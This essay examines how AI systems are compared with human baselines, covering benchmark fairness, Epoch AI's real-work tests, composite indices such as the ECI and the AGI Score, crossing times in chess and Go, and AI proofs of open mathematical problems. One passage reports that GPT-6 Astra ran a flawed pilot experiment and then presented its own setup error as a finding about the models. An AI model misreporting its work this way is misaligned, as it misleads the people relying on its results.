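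An image-recognition program may confidently label a pattern a robin or a cheetah when people see only static. The program has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can call the picture static. Critics took such errors as proof that machine vision is nothing like ours. In 2019, Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou gave people a similar restriction by asking them to choose between labels or guess the machine's answer, and people picked the machine's label well above chance. Human and machine vision still differ, but by less than the original comparison implied.

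Firestone recommends placing human limits on machines and machine limits on humans where possible. Sometimes a fair comparison may require different tasks. For instance, psychologists measure how long babies look at an event, rather than asking them whether it surprised them. Burnell and colleagues adopt the conflicting rule that people and AI systems should get the same tasks and instructions. Identical instructions are easier to audit, but they may suit one side better.

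Giving people more preparation than models can change how their scores compare. Language models had done badly on nested sentences such as "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are here", in which the verb has to agree with a noun several words back. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, noticed that the human participants had received instructions and practice, while the models had received neither. When he put a few examples in the prompt, a large model did better than the people had.

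The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call the general problem *anthropocentric bias* and distinguish two forms of it. One is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the ability, when the cause may be incidental, such as a confusing instruction. The other is to dismiss a success because the model didn't reach it the way a human would. People accept that a pocket calculator can add, though it doesn't add the way a child does.

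The second point is a fair reply to some readings of the ConceptARC result. If a model's unintended rule keeps working on new puzzles, it is a real ability, whether or not a person would have thought of it. If the rule works only by accident on the puzzles in the test, the score overstates what the model can do. Telling these cases apart requires testing on new puzzles, and comparing the model's methods with ours doesn't help much. When Mitchell's group showed the models pictures instead of digits, the scores dropped sharply, but the models often still stated the intended rule and failed to apply it. Scoring only the output grids would therefore have overrated the models on digits and underrated them on pictures.

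When human baselines are used as a warning, underestimating a model's ability is usually more dangerous than overestimating it. A model that recalls a recipe for a poison is as useful to a poisoner as one that works it out from chemistry, so evidence that the model is only remembering offers little reassurance. The difference between recall and reasoning matters more when evaluators have to predict what a model could do on tasks they never tested.

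### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Giving models real work tests what their benchmark scores predict. If scores meant the same for models as for people, a model that outscores PhDs on science questions should make a good research assistant. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by hand against the standards they expect of a colleague. A score of 100% on a task would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand that task over to the model.

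The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't put AI 65% of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A PhD-level exam would be unlikely to expose this kind of mistake, because test-takers answer finished questions and don't have to judge whether the experiment was sound.

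Epoch AI published a second round with newer models on November 17. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

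A 17-point difference between two models that look equal on the index suggests that benchmark results are a poor guide to this kind of work. But the test is small, and the work comes from one organization. The test's human standard is also a set of expectations. There are no published scores from employees who did the same tasks under the same grading, and some of them might also fall short of 100%.

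The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. In October, Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and the organization now partly automates that step. As with GPQA Diamond, leaving out what one side has mastered makes that side look weaker. The finding that "None met the standard on any task" applies only to the tasks that remained, not to all of Epoch AI's work.

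The Remote Labor Index has a human baseline because it uses freelance projects that a professional has already completed for pay. Graders compare the AI's version with the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 produced work at least as good on 15.8% of the projects, up from 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Fable 5 also scored 87% on FrontierMath. A person with that score would be among the best problem solvers alive, and most employers would expect them to handle an ordinary freelance project.

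Part of this gap comes from how the scores count success. A benchmark gives credit for each question, but a client can't use a video with the wrong soundtrack. If a project had ten requirements and a model met each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰). A model can therefore score close to humans on a checklist and still fail most projects. Automation rates could also climb quickly, because a model that met each requirement 95% of the time would complete 60% of projects.

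Poor AI results on paid work are also less reassuring about AI's dangers than about job losses, because an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt to break into a computer system had a 16% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 83% of the time.

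## How composite scores are built and what happens when people are placed on them

Combining many benchmarks into one score avoids some weaknesses of a single test. A few errors in one answer key matter less among dozens of benchmarks, and when models reach the ceiling of an easy benchmark, harder ones can still distinguish them. But whoever builds the composite has to decide how much weight each benchmark gets and how to convert very different scores to one scale. Those decisions can place an ordinary person above a specialist, even if they hardly change the ranking of AI models.

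### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Students who take different exams are hard to compare, because 60% on a hard exam may reflect more ability than 80% on an easy one. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. A question counts as hard if even able students miss it, and a student counts as able if he or she answers hard questions correctly. Although each estimate depends on the other, a computer can find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers if enough students answer some of the same questions.

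Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar method to AI, with models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions. Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores climb from near zero to near the maximum over a narrow range of capability.

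For example, Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so the formula predicts 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. Suppose a much harder benchmark has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4. For GPT-4, 4 × (1.60 − 2.5) = −3.6, which gives a score of 3%. For GPT-5, 4 × (2.65 − 2.5) = 0.6, which gives 65%. The same 1.05 difference in capability produces a 10-point gap on WinoGrande and a 62-point gap on the harder benchmark.

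Researchers know only the scores and have to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from them. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models were tested on both models' benchmarks.

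The units are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty wouldn't change any of the predictions, so someone has to fix the scale. Ho and colleagues did this by setting WinoGrande's difficulty and slope, while Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. So Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 doesn't mean it is 16% more capable than GPT-5.

The ECI uses each benchmark's overall score, whereas ordinary item response theory uses the answers to individual questions. The ECI can therefore include benchmarks that publish only a total, but splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the models had answered no new questions.

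### What the index does well

The ECI's main advantage is that it stays useful longer than the benchmarks in it. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, and o1 and o3 would both score close to the maximum on WinoGrande, so neither test could show that the later model was better. A scale that combines easy and hard benchmarks can cover all four models, and it has no maximum score.

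The overall trend is also fairly stable. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. When they repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. They also checked whether developers had tuned their models to the benchmarks they advertise. Models scored 0.12 units higher on those benchmarks, equal to about two and a half months of progress, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

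For monitoring, the most useful result is that the method can detect a sudden acceleration. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress. With a realistic amount of noise in the scores, the method took two to three months to detect it. However, it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that didn't contain one. If progress accelerated in one out of ten periods and the method caught every case, only about 23% of its alerts would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to decide what to investigate further. On real data, it detected the speedup of April 2024, which at 1.95 times was just short of the doubling they were looking for.

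A single number describes a model's abilities only roughly, even when AI systems are compared with each other. Claude models do better than their overall scores predict on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, a picture-based geography test, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These differences among models are small compared with those between models and people.

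### Human groups fitted as if they were models

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed people on the scale by entering each human group in the data as if it were another model. When it included all 38 benchmarks, "Average Human" ranked above both "Domain Expert" and "Skilled Generalist", a group that included people with PhDs in other fields.

The cause was missing scores combined with the way the method defines difficulty. A benchmark counts as hard if AI models do badly on it, however easy people find it. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests and visual puzzles, which are easy for people but were hard for models. Skilled generalists had mostly taken difficult technical tests, so they got little credit for the common sense they presumably also had.

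Two of the human scores show how this works: ordinary people's 83.7% on SimpleBench and experts' 81.2% on GPQA Diamond. Suppose the computer estimates a difficulty of 2.6 for SimpleBench and 2.0 for GPQA Diamond, with a slope of 2 for both. Solving the formula for capability gives:

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

The ordinary people get 2.6 + 1.64 / 2 = 3.42, and the experts get 2.0 + 1.46 / 2 = 2.73. The ordinary people score higher even though they answered no chemistry questions. The experts would probably have done at least as well as them on SimpleBench, but the data include no SimpleBench score for experts.

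The Policy Lab tried filling the gaps with its own estimates of the missing scores. Most of the expert groups then moved above Average Human, which still ranked higher than it should have. The groups fell into the expected order only when the Lab removed eight benchmarks, leaving mainly technical and scientific ones:

| Human group | Estimated capability | Compared with AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | Passed in late 2022 |
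| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 | Equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | Slightly above GPT-5 (2.81) |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | Far above GPT-5 |

This order is weak evidence that the scale works for people, because the Lab kept only the benchmarks on which human and AI difficulty roughly agreed. It dropped the tests on which people had the clearest advantage over AI. That is reasonable for comparing technical skill, but the remaining benchmarks can't support a claim about human ability in general.

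The top of the table is especially uncertain. The figure for top performers is based on two scores of 90%, one from the best player on GeoBench and one from the olympiad medalist who took MATH. The Policy Lab's forecast that AI would reach this level by October 2027 depends on that figure and on the assumed pace of progress. Ho and colleagues' forecast puts the best models at only about 4.4 in October 2028, a year later. The two analyses use slightly different data, so their units may not match exactly, but a difference of more than a year is large for a forecast whose 95% interval is only ten months wide.

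### Four skills instead of one

A second version, from September 2026, gives each person or model four abilities instead of one. Its formula for the expected score is roughly:

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The θs are the test-taker's four abilities, and the as are how much each ability counts on that benchmark. d is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the score from guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options. A person can now be good at puzzles and bad at science without distorting the scale. Because the formula adds the abilities together, a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark required all its skills at once, but the estimates did not converge.

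The data are sparse for such a complicated model. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four skills. At first, repeated runs of the same analysis produced different sets of four skills, so the researchers added two assumptions. They required a domain expert to be at least as good as a skilled generalist at every skill, and a committee to be at least as good as one of its members. They also assumed that each new model in a family would probably improve on the last, although the data could override this.

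With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four skills, and the model predicted left-out scores far better than a version with one skill. The researchers named each skill after looking at the benchmarks that depended on it most. Their main results, from six of the ten runs, were:

| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI | Probably above average people, below experts |
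| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, questions on chemical and biological weapons | Above every human group, with 85–95% probability |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks such as freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests | Below people, but only older models had taken the tests |

The result for science is less impressive than it looks, because every model since 2023 ranks above all the human groups on this skill, including models that no scientist would have trusted with research. The benchmarks measure knowledge of facts from many fields more than the ability to do science. The result for older tests is even less informative, since nobody had given the main ones to a leading model.

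The other four runs, which place people differently, fit the scores just as well. They rate human groups much lower on agentic tasks, by an average of 2.71 units, and somewhat higher on puzzles, while the human ratings for science change by an average of only 0.04. By these ratings, AI is about to pass every human group on agentic tasks, whereas in the main results it matches a committee of experts in mid-2027. The existing scores are compatible with both answers, so running the analysis for longer wouldn't show which is right. To find out, more people would have to take the agentic tests.

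The ranking of experts above generalists is now an assumption, so it can't support the scale the way it might have if it had emerged from the data. The groups also changed between the two versions. The medalist's 90% on MATH was a top performer's score in the first and a domain expert's score in the second. The estimated 89.8% on MMLU moved from domain experts to top high-school students. A forecast of when AI will pass "domain experts" therefore refers to different people in each version.

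### The AGI Score

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues started from human psychology instead of from AI results. Their AGI Score, which they introduced in *A Definition of AGI*, covers ten broad abilities based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory from over a century of statistical research on which mental abilities go together. Each ability is worth 10% of the total:

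| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

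GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its total is out of date, but it shows how the score works. It scored zero on learning new things and retaining them, such as remembering a user's corrections in later conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues note that developers partly hide this weakness by letting a model read a very large amount of text at once. This can substitute for long-term memory on a short job, but not on one that takes weeks.

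Because the abilities come from research on people, the score doesn't depend on which tests AI happens to find hard. Scoring still requires judgment, since the framework lists tasks rather than providing a ready-made test. Anyone can grade a system by hand, and two graders may reach different totals. Weighting the ten abilities equally is also a choice. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20% and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74%. If those three counted for only 5% each, it would score about 49%.

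The more serious problem for detecting superhuman AI is that the score is capped at 100%. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proves theorems no mathematician could prove would get the same ten points. The total can rise as a system improves in its weak areas, but it can't measure how far the system exceeds a well-educated adult.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could be misleading. A system could score 90% with no ability to store memories and still be severely limited by its "amnesia". They recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

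### Averages that penalize weaknesses

An ordinary average lets a strength cancel out a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence shouldn't work this way, because a mind that can't remember or perceive is limited at almost everything. Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

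Each s is the score for one ability. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. At p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. For a system that scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another, the three averages are 50%, 30% and 18%.

The geometric mean of GPT-5's profile is zero, because one of the ten scores being multiplied is zero. Fourati's table gives 16% only because the calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. A number a thousand times smaller would halve the result to 8%, so the 16% does not measure anything about GPT-5. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to the weakest ability. If GPT-5 scored 30% for storing memories instead of zero, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from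 zero to 54%.

Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for every value of p from −1 to 1, which avoids choosing a single value. GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. In support, Fourati points out that versions of GPT-5 scored 10–18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to the ordinary average. This evidence is weak, since a percentage on one set of puzzles needn't match an average of ten abilities. The score also depends on the range of p chosen, and a range from 0 to 1 would have given GPT-5 a much higher score.

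If a strict average is used as an alarm, one weakness can hide a dangerous strength. Requiring strength in all ten of Google DeepMind's faculties has the same problem. An alarm would instead need p to be above 1. As p increases, the average gives more weight to strengths, and for very large values it approaches the single best score. The ten abilities would also need scores that could go above 100%.

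Researchers have begun to use the AGI Score for purposes it cannot support. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) needed a figure for machine ability relative to people for *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which models how reliance on AI might change human reasoning. They dropped vision and hearing from GPT-5's profile, sorted the other eight abilities into reasoning and knowledge, and calculated scores of 46.7 and 66.0. They combined these on a scale like an IQ test's and concluded that AI was at about 54% of the human level.

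On an IQ scale, 100 represents the average person, and 46.7 would be about three and a half standard deviations below average. In the AGI Score, 100% represents a highly proficient, well-educated adult, and 46.7% is a share of the available points. Jolakoski and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation and describe the 54% as a calibration "rather than a validated psychometric comparison". That description is fair, but people who quote the figure could easily leave out the caveat.

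### Whether equal gaps mean equal progress

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. But benchmark scores alone can't establish that these two rises are equally impressive, because the equal steps come from the S-shaped curve that the method assumes.

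To see why, replace each model's capability C with X = e^C and each benchmark's difficulty D with Y = e^D, then rewrite the formula as:

score = X^α / (X^α + Y^α)

Every predicted score is the same as before. On the original scale, GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 have capabilities of 1.60, 2.09 and 2.65, so the two steps are about equal. On the new scale, their capabilities are 5.0, 8.1 and 14.2, so the second step is nearly twice the first. Progress looks steady on the original scale and accelerating on the new one, and no benchmark result could show which is correct.

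Stretching the scale matters less for judging whether a model is above or below a human group, because it doesn't change their order, but it matters a lot for forecasts. A straight line from GPT-4 (released in March 2023) through GPT-5 (released in August 2025) reaches the Policy Lab's 4.53 for top performers around the end of 2029 on the original scale, but not until 2046 on the stretched scale.

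The best models have improved along a fairly straight line on the original scale, which is a good reason to prefer it for forecasting. But this pattern in past results doesn't show that each unit represents the same amount of ability. The same progress looks explosive when measured by METR's time horizons, which are based on how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, a steady gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies a model's time horizon by 7.6 every year.

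A time horizon has a unit that people understand, unlike an ECI score. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes a tradeoff in which the ECI can combine many kinds of benchmark because it isn't tied to anything outside them, but its scores are harder to interpret as a result.

Changes in the benchmarks can also distort the steps. Researchers design new tests to tell current models apart, and more than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used came out in or after April 2024, the month in which their method found progress speeding up. If the newer tests emphasize the kind of reasoning that newer models are best at, part of the acceleration could come from the tests. The method tries to separate model progress from differences between tests by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and slope, but this works only if the same basic curve suits every benchmark.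 The acceleration may still be real, since reasoning models arrived later that year and were a major advance.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much the spacing can matter in practice. Zhu built a scale similar to the ECI to study how fast the price of a given level of AI capability was falling. The scale uses ten anchor benchmarks to connect older models with newer ones. Six of them seemed to work differently for models released in different years, possibly because some models had seen the questions in training.

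Zhu then rebuilt the scale without those six benchmarks. The ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But the estimated yearly fall in prices shrank from 40–59% to 29–32%, where each range covers three methods of handling measurement error. The change was small enough to be chance under the method Zhu had chosen in advance, but clear under the other two. So an almost perfect match in rankings doesn't guarantee that the distances between models are right, and a forecast of when AI will pass a human group depends on those distances.

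### What would validate a composite

In educational testing, researchers break the case for using a score into a chain of steps, each of which needs its own evidence. Zhu applied four such steps to the AI scale. A scale that includes people would need further evidence at each one:

| Step | Zhu's result for AI models | Evidence needed for people |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: each benchmark works the same way for all test-takers | Failed, because of the six suspect benchmarks | Answers to individual questions from people and models of similar ability |
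| Generalization: other benchmarks would give similar results | Not established, because too few models took the same tests | The same people taking easy and hard tests of every kind |
| Extrapolation: the score predicts something outside the benchmarks | Passed | The same score predicting similar performance on real work for people and AI |
| Decision: the score is precise enough for its use | Passed | Error bars narrow enough to show whether a model is above a human group |

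The third step is easy to pass if the test is weak. Zhu's scale has a correlation of 0.88 with release date and agrees fairly well with LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI answers. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses the same kind of votes, for 53 models, as its main outside check on the ECI. But Zhu acknowledges that almost any sensible measure would pass, because newer models are better at most things. In a stricter check, Zhu compared the scale with models' answers to individual questions on five benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.73, and on chess puzzles it was only 0.10.

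A useful outside check of people's scores would be harder to pass. A specialist and a model that both scored 150 should do about equally well on new tasks that neither the benchmarks nor the model's training had covered. Even two AI models can fail this check. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the ECI but were 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own office work.

Imprecision is also a bigger problem for people than for models. Zhu expected the scale to be least precise for the best models, since they are closest to the ceiling on many tests, but found the opposite because researchers test leading models most often. The best human performers have some of the fewest scores, and a claim that AI has become superhuman depends on comparing it with them.

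One large study could supply much of the missing evidence. No participant would have to take all 38 benchmarks, because item response theory can connect people who answer different but overlapping sets of questions. Ordinary adults would need to attempt some of the science questions, and specialists some of the common-sense ones. The researchers should choose the benchmarks before seeing the results and should not impose a ranking on the human groups. They could also hold back some of the human scores and check whether the scale predicts them, which would be a much better test than checking whether the experts rank highest.

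## How much warning the human range gives and what can be measured above it

Even a scale that placed people correctly would fail as an alarm if AI crossed the human range before anyone could react. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has dated how long machines took to go from weak to best human performance at several tasks. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the longest crossing, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives the shortest. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, covers Go, and AI Impacts also has studies of English draughts (checkers) and the video game StarCraft. The last column shows how many tests a regulator could have run in that time by testing every six months:

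| Task | From | To | Time | Half-yearly tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best player, 2006 | About 49 years | 98 |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Best player, 2017 | At least 30 years | 60 or more |
| English draughts | Beginner | Above the best player | Over 30 years | Over 60 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years | 40 |
| ImageNet photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained annotator, 2015 | 3 years | 6 |

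Some of these dates are uncertain. The starting point for chess comes from a diagram in a 1999 book, and AI Impacts could not find the book's source. The end point is 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, above Garry Kasparov's 2851. Deep Blue's win in 1997 is not the end point because winning one match doesn't show that a machine is the stronger player overall.

Chess engines kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the best human players in 2006, so a regulator watching only the ratings would have seen nothing unusual that year. The engines gained about 43 rating points a year while rising from 800 to 2902, and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the best engine was rated 3558.

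The ImageNet crossing depends heavily on a tiny human sample. AI Impacts based the untrained level on five people, who got between 74% and 89% of the pictures right, with a median of 81%. Machines passed the median in 2012 but did not pass the best of the five until 2014, about a year before they passed the trained annotator. A regulator who started testing when machines passed the best of the five, rather than the median, would have had time for about two tests instead of six.

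### Whether the human range is wide or narrow

These studies grew out of an older dispute about how wide the range of human intelligence is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pictures intelligence as a line on which a "village idiot" and Einstein are almost at the same point, with other animals far below. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes how people infer from this picture that AI will need little extra work to get from the level of an ordinary person to that of a genius, so progress will look very fast when it reaches the human level. AI Impacts argues instead that the human range is substantial compared with the space below it.

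The forum essay *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* explains that the width of the human range matters for safety because it determines how long people have between AI good enough to change the economy and AI good enough to threaten human survival. The essay argues that the range is wide, because typical practitioners of many skills are much closer to beginners than to the best ones.

It is still puzzling that people with nearly identical brains differ so much. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) considers several explanations. One, from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, is that people share a good design but carry different harmful mutations, a few of which can make it work badly. Another is that people do arithmetic with mental machinery that evolved for something else, and some are better at accessing it. But that wouldn't explain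 why people differ at driving, which relies on abilities the brain did evolve for, such as recognizing objects and coordinating movement. Alexander's impression at the time was that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

Width is only half of what determines the warning time:

time in the human range = width of the range ÷ speed of progress

Chess engines took 49 years to cover about 2,100 rating points. At ten times that speed, they would have taken under five years. The chess and Go studies are good evidence against Yudkowsky's picture of a narrow range, but weak evidence that AI will cross the next range slowly, because AI developers now have far more money and computing power than the early chess programmers had.

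### Mathematics from the Olympiad to open problems

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores.

The Olympiad is a contest for school students, and its problems have known solutions. Soon afterwards, AI began to settle questions that nobody had answered. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases. In January 2026, a write-up appeared of an AI proof that resolved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's many problems. By May, AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a much better-known claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On September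 8, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down after a smooth start. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. A proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

In about 14 months, AI went from matching the best school students in mathematics to solving one of the field's most famous problems. A regulator that tested every January and July would have seen a gold medal in July 2025, a minor open problem solved in January 2026 and the unit distance result in July 2026. By its next test in January 2027, AI had solved two Millennium problems. Scores on cyberattack tests also jumped in 2026.

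An alarm set at gold-medal level would have given useful warning, going off about 14 months before the Navier–Stokes result, or perhaps eight months before if the regulator had just missed the Olympiad. An alarm set at "better than every mathematician" would have given no warning, because the proofs themselves were the evidence that AI had reached that level. If the regulator had kept using Olympiad problems after July 2025, it might have seen nearly full marks each time, with little sign that anything had changed.

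### Why tests written by people stop working near the top

Suppose one model gets 1 question in 100 wrong and another 1 in 1,000. On a test of 50 questions, the first has a 61% chance of full marks (0.99⁵⁰) and the second 95%. More often than not, both will score 100%, although one makes ten times as many mistakes. A test of several thousand questions could separate them, but only if its answer key had far fewer errors than the models make.

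The answer key also becomes a limit. A careful reader could spot the errors in SuperGLUE's key, but near the top a model may know more than the people who wrote the key. Manheim gives a chess example in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. In 1970, researchers could have measured chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade the programs' moves. This would have ranked programs well for decades but stopped working by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won.

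In 2026, Chandra and colleagues asked physics specialists for 50 unpublished research problems, each with a definite answer that would be hard to guess. One problem asked for the four-dimensional version of a calculation that a published paper on black holes had done in five dimensions. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to adapt it. Most of the problems similarly require known techniques and great care rather than a new theory. They cover so many specialties that no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them.

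With web search, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at about $2.33 each. Without it, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46. Astra seemed to have failed several more when Chandra and colleagues first marked the answers, but they took these problems back to the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra had answered all of the disputed problems correctly.

No group of people sat this test, so it has no human baseline in the usual sense, but the experts' original solutions provide a rough one. If only two of those solutions were wrong, the experts together scored 96% on problems they had written themselves, below Astra's 98%. Some experts had also used AI to help solve the problems. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best models may have surpassed the best human researchers at concrete calculations, which seems fair.

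Comparing Astra's answers with the experts' helped correct the answer key, but it would not have revealed an error if Astra and an expert had made the same mistake. The method also relied on experts recognizing their mistakes once someone showed them where to look, which may be harder in subjects without exact answers.

Even with a corrected key, the test can't show how far Astra is above the experts, because Astra solved all but one of the 50 problems. That problem, which no other model solved either, gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it, and the intended solution involved some play on the terms of the question. A future model that solves all 50 might be slightly better than Astra or vastly better. The test still separates weaker models, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 27.

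### Proofs that a computer checks

In some fields, checking an answer is far easier than finding it. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs so that a small program can check every step against fixed rules of logic. The program works just as well on proofs that no person could have found, so a test that uses it isn't limited to problems people can already solve.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a proof can be checked even when it is far too long for a person to read through. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on November 20, 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks.

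Computer checking works for mathematics, much of theoretical computer science, and software whose required behavior someone has specified precisely. People still have to make sure that the formal statement says what they intended, because a program can correctly check a proof of the wrong theorem. Most work has no formal statement. Chandra and colleagues observe that AI has not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, and point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late, after someone has built a theory and worked out which question to apply it to.

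A proof also sets only a lower bound on an AI's ability. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859 and the Erdős problem may have attracted little attention, but neither fact measures difficulty on a scale that a regulator could track. A single success doesn't show how much of the work the AI did, since Alpöge guided the approach part of the way. A regulator could get closer to a scale by publishing a list of open problems in advance and counting how many each new model solves without help. The count would have no ceiling until the problems ran out, but it would give little indication of how much harder one problem was than another.

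### Ratings from direct competition

Games have another way around the answer key, which is to let the systems play each other. In the Elo system used for chess, a player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Under the Elo formula, a chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. By the same formula, the 2006 version of Rybka, which already outrated every person, would score only about 2% against the best engine of 2020. Tests against people alone would have shown little more than that both engines usually win.

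Grace uses the same reasoning to date when AI overtook the best human Go players. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, but the match had only three games, too few to show who was stronger. In October, a new version won 89 games out of 100 against the May version, a lead of about 363 Elo points. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half.

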